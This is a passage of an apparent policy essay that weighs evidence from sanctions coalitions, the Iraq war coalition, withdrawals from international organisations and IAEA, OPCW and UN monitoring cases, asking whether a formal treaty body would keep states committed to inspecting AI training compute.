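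His cost figures make this inference harder to accept. If partners had often resumed trade, the target's costs should have fallen, yet the largest ad hoc coalitions did nearly as much damage as the backed ones. His explanation must therefore depend mostly on targets expecting a collapse and waiting for it, whether or not it came.

The comparison also depends on very few coalitions. Drezner does not say how many cases at each level of cooperation had an organisation's backing, but his average costs fit only one combination: 12 of the 15 cases with modest cooperation and 7 of the 10 with significant cooperation. (The same method gives 23 backed cases in all, one fewer than the 24 he counts.) That leaves only six ad hoc coalitions at the two upper levels, and the grain embargo is probably one of them. The score of −2.376 describes a situation that occurred three times between 1914 and 1990,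 and the model produces it largely by extending a trend from 21 cases of minor cooperation.

It is also uncertain whether a backed coalition does better than a state acting alone. The 0.915 in the formula is statistically significant, which means that cooperation works better with an organisation than without one, but not necessarily that backed cooperation works better than no cooperation. The score for backed coalitions rises by only 0.321 with each level of cooperation, and a rough calculation from Drezner's published statistics puts the margin of error at about the same size or more. The −1.396 for backing is not statistically significant either. Drezner also ran the test with a simpler measure of success that ignores how large the original demand was. In that version, the 0.915 falls to 0.779 and narrowly misses significance, and backed cooperation scores higher than unilateral action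 only at the fourth level.

Organisations may also be selecting easier cases, since they can back only sanctions that enough of their members already support. *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, a recent working paper by Mertens, reports that organisations take part in only about a quarter of sanctions events in a newer database. Seeking their support is slow, and the leading state may have to soften its demands to get it. Mertens also cites research showing that richer states obtain this support more easily. In Drezner's data, however, organisations were more likely to back sanctions when the target was receiving outside help, so by that measure their cases look harder. But he had no measure of how much the members cared about the dispute, which matters most for whether they would stay.

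### Later tests

Bapat and Morgan (2009) used that newer database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* and found that sanctions by several states do succeed more often than sanctions by one. The puzzle Drezner set out to explain may therefore have come partly from the older data.

Bapat and Morgan still found that organisations matter, but their results support a different explanation. In the theory they tested, partners help when the coalition makes a single demand. When it makes several, the members may disagree about which matter most, and the target can exploit this unless an organisation holds them to a common position. This is a bargaining problem, which Drezner had ruled out as the cause of failure. If it is the main problem, an organisation would be less necessary for an AI agreement with one clear limit than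 for one with a long list of rules.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up, tested which findings held when the statistical model changed. It also included threats, because a list of imposed sanctions leaves out targets that gave in to a threat. The involvement of an organisation and severe costs to the target were the most consistent predictors of success. Mertens mentions a 2020 study by Weber and Schneider that also links an organisation's endorsement to success. The association Drezner found therefore also appears outside his data, but these studies too measure whether sanctions succeed and do not track what the members do.

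An organisation's backing might also help members to stay by making retaliation less likely, since retaliation gives them a reason to leave. Coalitions that are economically weaker than their target are more likely to face sanctions in return, and Mertens's analysis suggests that an organisation's support partly offsets this risk.

Early and Spice (2015), in *Economic Sanctions, International Institutions, and Sanctions Busters*, came closer to the question of commitment because they studied what members did. They tested whether states became "sanctions busters" by trading extensively with a target while others were sanctioning it. According to Early's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions*, in Cato Unbound, the study covers 164 episodes from 1950 to 2002 and the five organisations most active in imposing sanctions: the UN,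 the regional organisations of the Americas and Africa, and two relatively small organisations, the European Union and the Arab League.

When the EU or the Arab League imposed sanctions, their members were much less likely to become sanctions busters. Sanctions imposed by the three larger organisations had no such effect. Early and Spice expected this, because a large organisation has too few resources to watch all its members or to pay those that could profit from violating the sanctions. They also expected small organisations to have a stronger consensus behind their sanctions. Early points out that UN members routinely violated the sanctions against Iraq, which are also the source of Drezner's example of side payments.

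Five organisations are too few to show that size is the cause. Early notes that the EU and the Arab League differ in many ways, which makes it less likely that some other shared feature explains the result. Still, the consensus he mentions could explain much of it. EU members were especially likely to become sanctions busters when the EU stayed out, but the EU may have stayed out because some members wanted to keep trading. Even so, the finding weakens Drezner's general claim. An AI body open to every state would look more like the UN than the EU, and the evidence that the UN restrains its members is poor.

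### The coalition in Iraq

In March 2003 the White House named 48 other countries as members of a "coalition of the willing" for its invasion of Iraq. Some offered little more than political support. *Allied Participation in Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Carney, 2011), an official US Army history, counts 37 countries that sent about 150,000 ground troops in total between March 2003 and July 2009. The UN had been reluctant to endorse the invasion, and the United States commanded the coalition.

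The coalition was at its largest almost immediately. British forces alone peaked at 46,000 in March and April 2003, according to Christoff (2007), in *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq*, testimony to Congress by a GAO official. By December all the partners together had 24,000 troops in Iraq, and the number continued to fall:

| Date | Countries with troops in the coalition, excluding the US | Their troops |
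|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | 33 | 24,000 |
| July 2006 | 26 | over 18,000 |
| May 2007 | 25 | 12,600 |
| September 2007 | 25 | over 12,000 |

The figures for December 2003 and May 2007 come from Christoff, those for July 2006 from the Congressional Research Service (2006), and those for September 2007 from its 2007 update. The two sources may not have counted in exactly the same way.

More countries left than the table suggests. Thirty-eight countries besides the United States had troops in Iraq at some point between December 2003 and May 2007, so about 13 left while five others arrived. Eight withdrew in 2004. In mid-April, Spain's new government announced that it would withdraw its 1,300 troops, and it brought them home much sooner than American officials had expected. Honduras and the Dominican Republic announced withdrawals shortly afterwards.

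These exits seem to have influenced one another, but the effect did not spread far. Mello (2020) reports in *Paths towards Coalition Defection* that Honduras belonged to a Spanish-led brigade and that its government used Spain's exit as an opportunity to end an unpopular deployment. Poland, which commanded a division with troops from a dozen countries, stayed through a change of government. South Korea enlarged its contingent and became the third-largest contributor. Even if members' decisions depended on one another, most members' participation evidently did not depend on Spain's.

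Many governments that stayed in the Iraq coalition reduced their contributions. Between December 2003 and May 2007, the number of countries fell by about a quarter, but the number of troops fell by almost half. Cantir, in a University of Kansas dissertation, gives the example of the Czech Republic, which stayed in the coalition but cut its force from an initial 300 soldiers to about 20 by the middle of 2008.

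Coalition members received side payments even though there was no organisation to channel them. By March 2007 the United States had spent about $1.5 billion on transport, food, equipment and other support for troops from 20 countries. Two thirds of this went to Poland and the countries under its command. The United States also gave military aid worth $525 million to ten contributors. Poland stayed, but the governments of four of the ten (Bulgaria, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Hungary) announced early withdrawals. South Korea, which was on neither list of recipients, also stayed. Payments may have kept some poorer members in Iraq for longer, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a country in the coalition.

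### Elections, new leaders and casualties

Researchers disagree about why governments withdrew their troops from Iraq. Tago (2009), in *When Are Democratic Friends Unreliable?*, followed 37 partner states month by month. Sixteen of them withdrew unilaterally. He used a Cox model, which estimates how different circumstances change the chance that a state still in the coalition will leave at a given time. Elections made states leave sooner. Tago argues that a leader whose challenger opposed the deployment would end it to win the election, even at the risk of damaging relations with the United States. Neither a change of leader nor strong parliamentary control over the use of force predicted when states left.

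Mello came to a different conclusion about elections. He studied 51 leaders of 29 democracies up to the end of 2008, and 18 of the leaders announced an early withdrawal. He counted 31 leaders who faced an election, but only two of them, Hipólito Mejía of the Dominican Republic and Pedro Santana Lopes of Portugal, announced a withdrawal in the two months before it. He argues that leaders preferred to withdraw well before an election, to get an unpopular war off the agenda before they campaigned.

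This contradicts Tago less than it seems to, because Mello applied different rules to leaders who left and leaders who stayed. He counted a leader who stayed as facing an election if one took place at almost any time in that leader's tenure, but counted a leader who left only if the announcement came within two months of an election. Most of those who left therefore ended up in the group without elections. If a country votes every four years, two months is about 4 per cent of the time, so chance alone would put fewer than one of the 18 announcements in that period. Two fell within it, which is too few to prove much, but is no evidence that leaders avoided withdrawing before elections.

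Mello and Tago agree that a new leader did not by itself make a country withdraw. Having made a commitment personally gave leaders little reason to keep it. In Mello's study, leaders who had sent the troops themselves were about as likely to announce an early withdrawal (ten of 29, or 34 per cent) as those who had inherited the deployment (eight of 22, or 36 per cent).

The new leader's politics mattered more. In Australia, Hungary, Italy, Slovakia and Spain, the leaders who inherited the deployment and ended it came from the left, and several had promised withdrawal in their election campaigns. The pattern may differ in other wars. In *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015) found that changes of leader did make withdrawal more likely across the coalitions of that period.

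Casualties led to withdrawal less consistently than the best-known cases suggest. The Philippines withdrew after insurgents kidnapped a contractor and threatened to behead him, and Latvia after a patrol lost two soldiers in December 2006. Mello finds that deaths, combined with other conditions, contributed to many of the early withdrawals. Yet his figures imply that 9 to 11 of the 26 leaders whose country had suffered deaths withdrew early, compared with 7 to 9 of the other 25, which is a small difference at most. Tago, however, found that combat deaths made withdrawal substantially more likely, and his month-by-month method is better suited to detecting a reaction to a particular event.

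Members of an AI agreement would not lose soldiers by taking part, so the findings on elections and party politics are more relevant to it. They suggest that the agreement would be in most danger when an opposition party campaigned against it. It would be safer if the main parties in each country supported it from the start.

One domestic safeguard did keep Romania in the Iraq coalition. The prime minister, Călin Popescu-Tăriceanu, formally proposed withdrawal, but the Supreme Defence Council, chaired by a president who favoured the deployment, rejected the proposal. This is a single case, and Tago found no general effect from dividing power within governments. Still, one leader would find it harder to pull a state out of an AI agreement if exit required the consent of two rival institutions.

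### Would an organisation have kept them in?

The coalition in Iraq had some UN support. The Security Council recognised the multinational force in October 2003, and the force's UN mandate ran until the end of 2008. Drezner might have classed this as organisational backing, since his definition includes an organisation officially condoning an action. Spain and others still left, which is consistent with what Early and Spice found about UN sanctions.

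The end of the mandate had a clearer effect. Once the mandate expired, countries that wanted to keep troops in Iraq needed their own agreement with the Iraqi government. Of the 29 democracies that Mello studied, only Australia, Romania and the United Kingdom signed one. The fixed end date let the rest leave together without breaking a promise.

NATO's training mission in Iraq allows a closer comparison, because some governments took part in both the mission and the American-led force. Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Portugal all withdrew from that force. In June 2007, the Congressional Research Service listed all four among the NATO countries supporting the effort in Iraq from outside it, and Christoff records that they were contributing to the training mission. Drezner's theory predicts this, because abandoning a NATO mission would have weakened an alliance that each government depended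 on for its own defence. But training Iraqi forces was safer than patrolling, so the four governments may have chosen the training mission because it was easier, not because NATO was a stronger organisation.

NATO's operation in Afghanistan did involve combat, and a newly elected leader withdrew troops from it too. Pilster and colleagues give the example of François Hollande, who announced in 2012 that French combat troops would begin to leave that July. France remained in NATO. A military alliance can survive losing one member from one operation because it has other functions. An AI regime would depend much more on a single operation, inspection, so a state that closed its data centres to inspectors would have left in the most important respect, even if it kept its seat.

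## Whether formal organisations keep their members

The case for building AI monitoring around a treaty and a permanent secretariat, instead of a looser coalition, rests on three premises:

- States rarely leave formal organisations.
- The organisation itself keeps them there, and the same governments would be less committed without it.
- An organisation that monitored powerful states would keep its members just as well.

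Legal exits are rare, but it is much less certain that organisations are the reason. Several monitoring bodies are in serious trouble even though hardly any of their members have left. Drezner's results on sanctions do not settle whether organisations are the reason, because he had no record of who stayed.

### How often states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) gives the fullest count of exits. Its database, compiled mainly from news reports, covers 534 formal organisations and records 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. About half of the states that left later returned. Withdrawals have not become more frequent, even though the number of organisations has grown.

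Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave international organisations. They regard most threats, and many withdrawals, as bargaining. A government that has failed to change an organisation from inside threatens to leave, and the other members must decide how much they value its membership. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates mail between countries. It won lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended.

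An organisation can therefore keep a member by giving in to it. The postal union could do this and still serve its purpose. An AI inspectorate that kept a large member by agreeing to visit fewer of its data centres would weaken the monitoring it was set up to do.

States seldom leave treaties either. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examined 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified them 74,255 times and left unilaterally 572 times, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. This ratio doesn't give a state's chance of leaving in a given year, because some ratifications were more than sixty years old by 2010 and others were new.

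Only 222 of the 572 exits were initial ones; the other 350 came after another state had left the same treaty. Some of these later exits probably had the same cause as the first, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's conclusion that most exits from organisations are one-offs. They make an exception that matters for AI: when an economically or politically powerful state leaves, others become more likely to follow. Eight more countries, including France and Belgium, left the UN Industrial Development Organization between the United Kingdom's exit in 2012 and the end of 2017.

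Organisations usually survive the withdrawal of members. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found no general link between withdrawals and an organisation's end. The exit of a founding member did increase the risk, but the exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back. The United States and China, the two states that matter most to an AI regime, would probably be both founders and its most powerful members. The first finding therefore suggests that losing either would put the regime at greater risk, while the second suggests that the regime would tend to survive.

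Survival is also a low standard. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count an organisation as alive if it has at least three members, keeps its secretariat and has held a plenary meeting in the past ten years. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) applied a stricter test to international economic organisations: whether they were still making progress towards their goals. She judged about half of them to be alive and about 10 per cent to be dead. The remaining 38 per cent, roughly, were "zombies", which continued to operate but achieved little. A state has hardly any reason to leave a zombie organisation, because membership requires almost nothing of it. The memberships counted in the low exit rate therefore include many that do not constrain anyone.

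The return rate is less reassuring for AI, because a state can stay away for years while the technology changes quickly. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave once more on 31 December 2026. UNESCO could wait five or even twenty years for a member to return, but at the pace of change that Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, a five-year absence would span between two and ten generations of AI systems.

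Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals, and states were no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. They cite a 2021 study by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild that found more withdrawals from organisations with more authority, and a 2024 study by Dijkstra and Ghassim that found no relationship. Even if authority makes no difference on average, that may not hold for an AI inspectorate, which would need the authority to enter a superpower's most valuable facilities. Few organisations have ever had that authority.

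### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies as soon as possible. At the historical rate, all the world's governments together would take nearly two decades to make that many withdrawals.

The order *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 inside it. The UN bodies include the voluntary UN Register of Conventional Arms. For these bodies, "withdrawal" means that the United States will stop taking part or paying, as far as the law permits.

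The list challenges the historical pattern less than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of them are on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. A few of the UN bodies, including the UN University, have no member states, so there is no membership to give up.

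For this one government, formal memberships lasted better than informal ones, but the reason may be its influence in the organisations more than their formality. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe that it plans to leave smaller bodies where it has less influence and whose work the administration dislikes.

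It is unclear how many of the 66 exits have taken legal effect. The most prominent is from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which no country has ever left. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026) report in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* that it is legally uncertain whether a president can withdraw from the convention unilaterally, because the Senate approved it in 1992. The convention also requires a year's notice, so the exit cannot take effect before January 2027. The administration had already skipped the annual emissions inventory that the convention requires, so monitoring stopped well before membership could end.

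Other departures have gone ahead. The United States has left the World Health Organization, and in September 2026 it gave notice that it was leaving a Council of Europe anti-corruption body, as ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported. That body checks whether its members meet agreed standards, and the United States had belonged to it since 2000, according to Phoenix News, a Chinese outlet. This is a closer parallel to AI monitoring than leaving a timber organisation, because the anti-corruption body examined the United States' own conduct.

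### Whether membership binds or only screens

Even if every organisation were active, a low exit rate would not show that organisations hold their members, because governments may be choosing agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were replying to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaty commitments with very little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs and his co-authors called the amount of change that a treaty requires its "depth". The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment must be to prevent it.

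In Fearon's model, a treaty is shallowest when the payoff from defecting (T) is no higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation (R). Even a government that cares nothing about the future will then comply, so no organisation is needed. A cap on large training runs would be shallow for a country without frontier developers and very deep for the United States or China. If 100 countries joined and 98 complied, the compliance rate would be no use for judging the regime unless one knew which two had not complied.

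Comparing members with outsiders can overstate a treaty's effect, because the states that join may be those that would have complied anyway. Suppose that 60 states like a rule and would follow it 95 per cent of the time with or without a treaty, while another 40 would follow it half the time. If only the 60 join, members comply 95 per cent of the time and outsiders 50 per cent. The treaty seems to raise compliance by 45 percentage points, although it has not changed any state's behaviour.

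The best-known attempt to separate the two effects is a 2000 study by the political scientist Beth Simmons of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A state that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. IMF members could put off accepting it, often for decades, so Simmons could compare those that had accepted with those that had not. She found that states that had accepted were less likely to impose restrictions.

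Jana von Stein challenged this result in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She argued that states chose to accept Article VIII partly for reasons that no data set records, such as how strongly a government intended to keep its payments open. Her statistical model allowed these reasons to affect both that choice and the state's later behaviour. Once she corrected for them, the legal commitment had little effect of its own. IMF practice made some screening likely, because since 1960 the Fund had encouraged governments to remove their restrictions, as far as possible, before accepting the article.

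Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that willing states join does not show that joining has no effect. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden influences were distributed. They instead matched states that had accepted Article VIII with similar states that had not, and found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate.

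Matching does not remove von Stein's objection, since two governments can look alike in the data and still have different intentions. Her correction is reliable only if its assumptions hold. On balance, the exchange makes it plausible that legal commitments have some effect, but does not establish how large. It also concerns a promise whose violation banks and traders can easily see. Neither side tested whether a commitment holds when a government could gain a military advantage by secretly abandoning it.

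Better evidence would come from states whose original reasons for joining have disappeared. Suppose ten of the 60 willing states above later elect reluctant governments. If the treaty only screened for willing states, compliance among those ten should fall to 50 per cent. If it settled at 80 per cent, membership would account for the other 30 points. States that joined for unrelated reasons, such as to meet the terms of a trade deal, would also be informative. An AI treaty could produce some evidence itself if members had to report their training compute for a year or two before any limits applied. Inspectors could then see whether joining had changed anything.

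The withdrawal data come close to this kind of test. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to leave once their preferences diverge from those of other members, as the screening argument predicts. States whose power is declining are also more likely to leave, because they expect to have less bargaining power later. A government losing its lead in AI would be in this position. But the preferences of many governments must have diverged over more than a century, and only 387 withdrawals followed. To measure how well organisations keep their members, researchers would need to know how many states stayed after their preferences diverged.

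Leaving does harm a state's standing, which gives members some reason to stay. Schmidt found that in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it than before, while states outside the treaty did not react in this way. More prominent exits had larger effects, and only exits from security and economic treaties harmed cooperation on other subjects. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) report in *Exit from International Organizations* that a country that leaves is also more likely to be downgraded by political risk firms and less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

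These consequences might deter a government with a minor grievance, but would hardly deter one that expected to gain a lasting military advantage by leaving an AI agreement. A state may also avoid some of them by remaining a member but no longer cooperating.

### The IAEA in North Korea and Iran

The IAEA has experienced both kinds of retreat. Most states accept its inspections because they belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

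North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but did not admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. The inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In June 1994 it left the IAEA. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The following month it declared its withdrawal from the NPT complete, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

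The IAEA detected the problem, and diplomats used the time the notice period gave them. But membership mattered much less than access. Inspectors worked in North Korea for eight years after it left the IAEA, because a separate bargain gave its government a reason to admit them. When that bargain collapsed, they had to leave within days.

Iran, by contrast, is still a party to the NPT but has kept inspectors out of almost all its nuclear facilities. An IAEA report reproduced by the Iranian news site Tabnak describes how this happened. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed for years to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's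 president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that no state may suspend its inspection agreement under the NPT.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the September agreement void.

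A second war began on 28 February 2026. As of 13 November, inspectors had recently been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 attacks, the agency had calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The agency can no longer confirm where this uranium is or that Iran has not diverted any of it.

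The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 in favour, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah. Russia and China have vetoes on the Council, so a strong response is unlikely.

Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one who pointed to the American withdrawals from more than 60 bodies and asked why the West should object if Iran did the same. This argument is more a justification after the fact than a cause, but it shows how one government's exits can make another's easier to defend, even when the agreements are unrelated. In mid-November, leaving the NPT was still only a demand by members of parliament, judging by state broadcaster Press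 TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

Iran is an imperfect test of whether formal organisations work, since hardly any inspection system could be expected to run normally while other states were bombing the sites. Because Iran has remained a member, it is still legally bound to admit inspectors, the agency still reports on its failure to do so, and both sides have a procedure to return to. But the other members no longer know where Iran's uranium is, which is what they joined to learn.

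### Inspecting powerful states

Neither Iran nor North Korea is a great power. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), and each chooses which of its civilian facilities to open to the IAEA. The agency's long record therefore contains very little evidence about how a great power would react to compulsory inspection.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, completed in 2017, and that of the United States, completed in 2023. Both governments accepted years of inspection at sensitive military sites and stayed in the organisation, although Western governments accuse Russia of keeping an undeclared nerve agent programme. This is the best evidence that a standing body can inspect powerful states. Yet Downs and his co-authors would ask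 how much the two countries were giving up. Chemical weapons had lost most of their military value to both countries by the 1990s, whereas frontier AI systems are becoming more valuable every year.

The OPCW still has all 193 of its member states, so a count of withdrawals would not reveal its current shortage of money. In November 2026 its director general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the annual budget was missing. Most of the shortfall comes from the United States, which by October had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). All divisions were to pause operational activities from 1 December, as TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports, and the agency may have to delay destroying chemical weapons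 found in Syria.

Other organisations have the same weakness. Bloomberg's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out of Money on US, China Standoff* described a similar crisis at the IAEA in 2023, and United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025) gives figures for the UN's regular budget:

| Organisation | Date | Unpaid | Share of the budget | Largest debtors |
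|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 2023 | €220 million | 34% | US €77 million, China €60 million |
| UN regular budget | September 2025 | $1.87 billion | 53% | US $1.5 billion, China $192 million |
| OPCW | November 2026 | about €20 million | 25% | US, about €14 million in October |

These are snapshots from different points in the year, and some of the money arrived later. Bloomberg notes that the United States has traditionally paid the IAEA late in the year. But governments also use their contributions to influence an organisation's decisions, and late payments can disrupt inspections.

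The IAEA is short of money again. According to an opinion article in The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), the United States and China are responsible for 45 per cent of its annual budget and both have been paying late. In June Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Members can lose their votes once they are more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can do considerable damage before it faces any penalty.

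An AI inspectorate that charged its members according to their wealth would depend on the same two countries for funding, and these would also be the countries it most needed to inspect. Either could reduce the number of inspections by paying late, without refusing any visits.

### The UN panel on North Korea and its replacement

For fifteen years, a UN Panel of Experts investigated violations of the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea. Although the panel belonged to a formal organisation, the Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the panel closed the following month. The panel had recently been investigating reports that North Korea was shipping arms to Russia. The sanctions remained in force because they had no expiry date.

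In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. All eleven were still taking part in September 2026, when the team published *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). In late October eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement supporting continued monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

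Formal organisations do not always hold together better than ad hoc coalitions. A UN body ended after fifteen years although no state had left the UN, and the coalition that took over its work has kept all its members for two years.

The team's cohesion is less impressive than it sounds because its only members are governments that already wanted someone to watch North Korea, all of them American allies or close partners. Von Stein's argument about screening fits this group well. The members contribute information but do not submit to inspection. Two years is also a short time, and they have not yet had to give up much to stay.

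The MSMT has less reach than the UN panel had. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts, and the Security Council had called on all states to cooperate with it. The MSMT relies on information from its members and on public sources. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean labourers are working abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. Any estimate would have a wide range because North Korea is secretive, but a group without Russia or China is poorly placed to narrow it. The team did contact 35 countries before publication, and included replies that gave substantial new information.

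North Korea dismisses the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as illegal because it is outside the UN, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The participating governments do not seem to regard the team as an adequate substitute for the Security Council's panel. They urge the Council to restore the panel in its old form in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

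### What formal status prevents and what it permits

A standing organisation makes it harder for states to leave abruptly and easier to resume monitoring after a disruption. Inspectors returned to Iran within five months of the 2025 war because the agency, its staff and the inspection agreement still existed. An ad hoc group would have had to assemble a team and negotiate access first.

Formal voting rules can also produce a finding that powerful members dislike. Neither Russia nor China has a veto on the IAEA's board, so they could not stop it from referring Iran to the Security Council. An organisation's founders can therefore choose whether to give members a veto.

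The leading AI states would have strong reasons to insist on a veto. A veto protects a government from decisions it cannot accept, and also gives it a reason to stay, because it would lose the veto by leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mention the American veto when they discuss why the United States is staying in the UN. But Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. An AI body might need vetoes to attract and keep the United States and China as members, but it might then be unable to inspect either country.

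Informal coalitions can also depend on large contributors, as the American payments to coalition partners in Iraq showed, but formal organisations concentrate the risk. Each member of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team supplies information from its own government, so the team could carry on if one member lost interest. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons pays its inspectors from a common budget, so one large contributor that fails to pay its dues can halt work that the other 192 members support.

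A state that stays a member but refuses access is harder to deal with than one that leaves, because its legal status gives it some protection. Schmidt measured what happens to countries that quit, but nobody has shown that countries which stay and refuse access face similar consequences. A treaty could reduce the difference by treating a prolonged refusal as withdrawal, with the same loss of benefits. Other members would have to agree that the refusal had happened and was unjustified, and enforcement often stalls at that stage.

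Monitoring is also easier to end if it lapses unless members agree to renew it. The North Korea panel needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, so Russia could end it with a veto. The IAEA's inspection agreements continue for as long as a state belongs to the NPT, so Iran has had to defy its agreement openly. If the United States and China each had to approve an AI inspectorate's mandate every year, either could end the inspections without leaving the organisation or breaking its rules.

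## How monitoring reassures members, and how it can drive them out

Vetoes and renewal votes affect how easily a state can end inspections. Whether it wants to end them depends partly on what it learns about the other members. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that verification can be imperfect as long as cheating is detectable and leaves a state worse off than complying would.

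Evidence that others are complying gives members the reassurance Drezner described, and in Fearon's model quick detection of violations helps keep states in the agreement. But monitoring can also drive members out if it leads to false accusations or exposes secrets they need to protect.

### What members could learn about one another

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. They break the task of verifying it into four questions:

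- Did each declared job happen as its operator described it?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Did any known data centre also run a large job that nobody declared?
- Does anyone have a large cluster that nobody declared?

Satisfactory answers to all four questions would rule out a large violation, except one made up of many small ones. But a state determined to cheat needs only one gap and will look for the widest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest of the four points. If inspectors could reconstruct every declared training run but could not find hidden clusters, members would have little reason to stay.

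### From declarations to chip counts

Monitoring would begin with members' own reports. Belfield (2025) lists what a company could disclose before a large training run in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, including the expected dates, the training compute, and the location, owner and power supply of the cluster. Companies already hold this information, so reporting it would take little effort. They may object to publishing it, because competitors could infer their costs and release dates. Belfield would let them give the sensitive parts only to trusted bodies such as their home governments. In an international agreement, some of the information would have to be shared more widely.

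Declarations are useful even before anyone visits a site, because their entries have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a member declares 10,000 H100 chips and says that they spent 100 days on one training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At an optimistic 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could have done about 86 times that much computation in 100 days. The member would have to explain what else the chips were doing.

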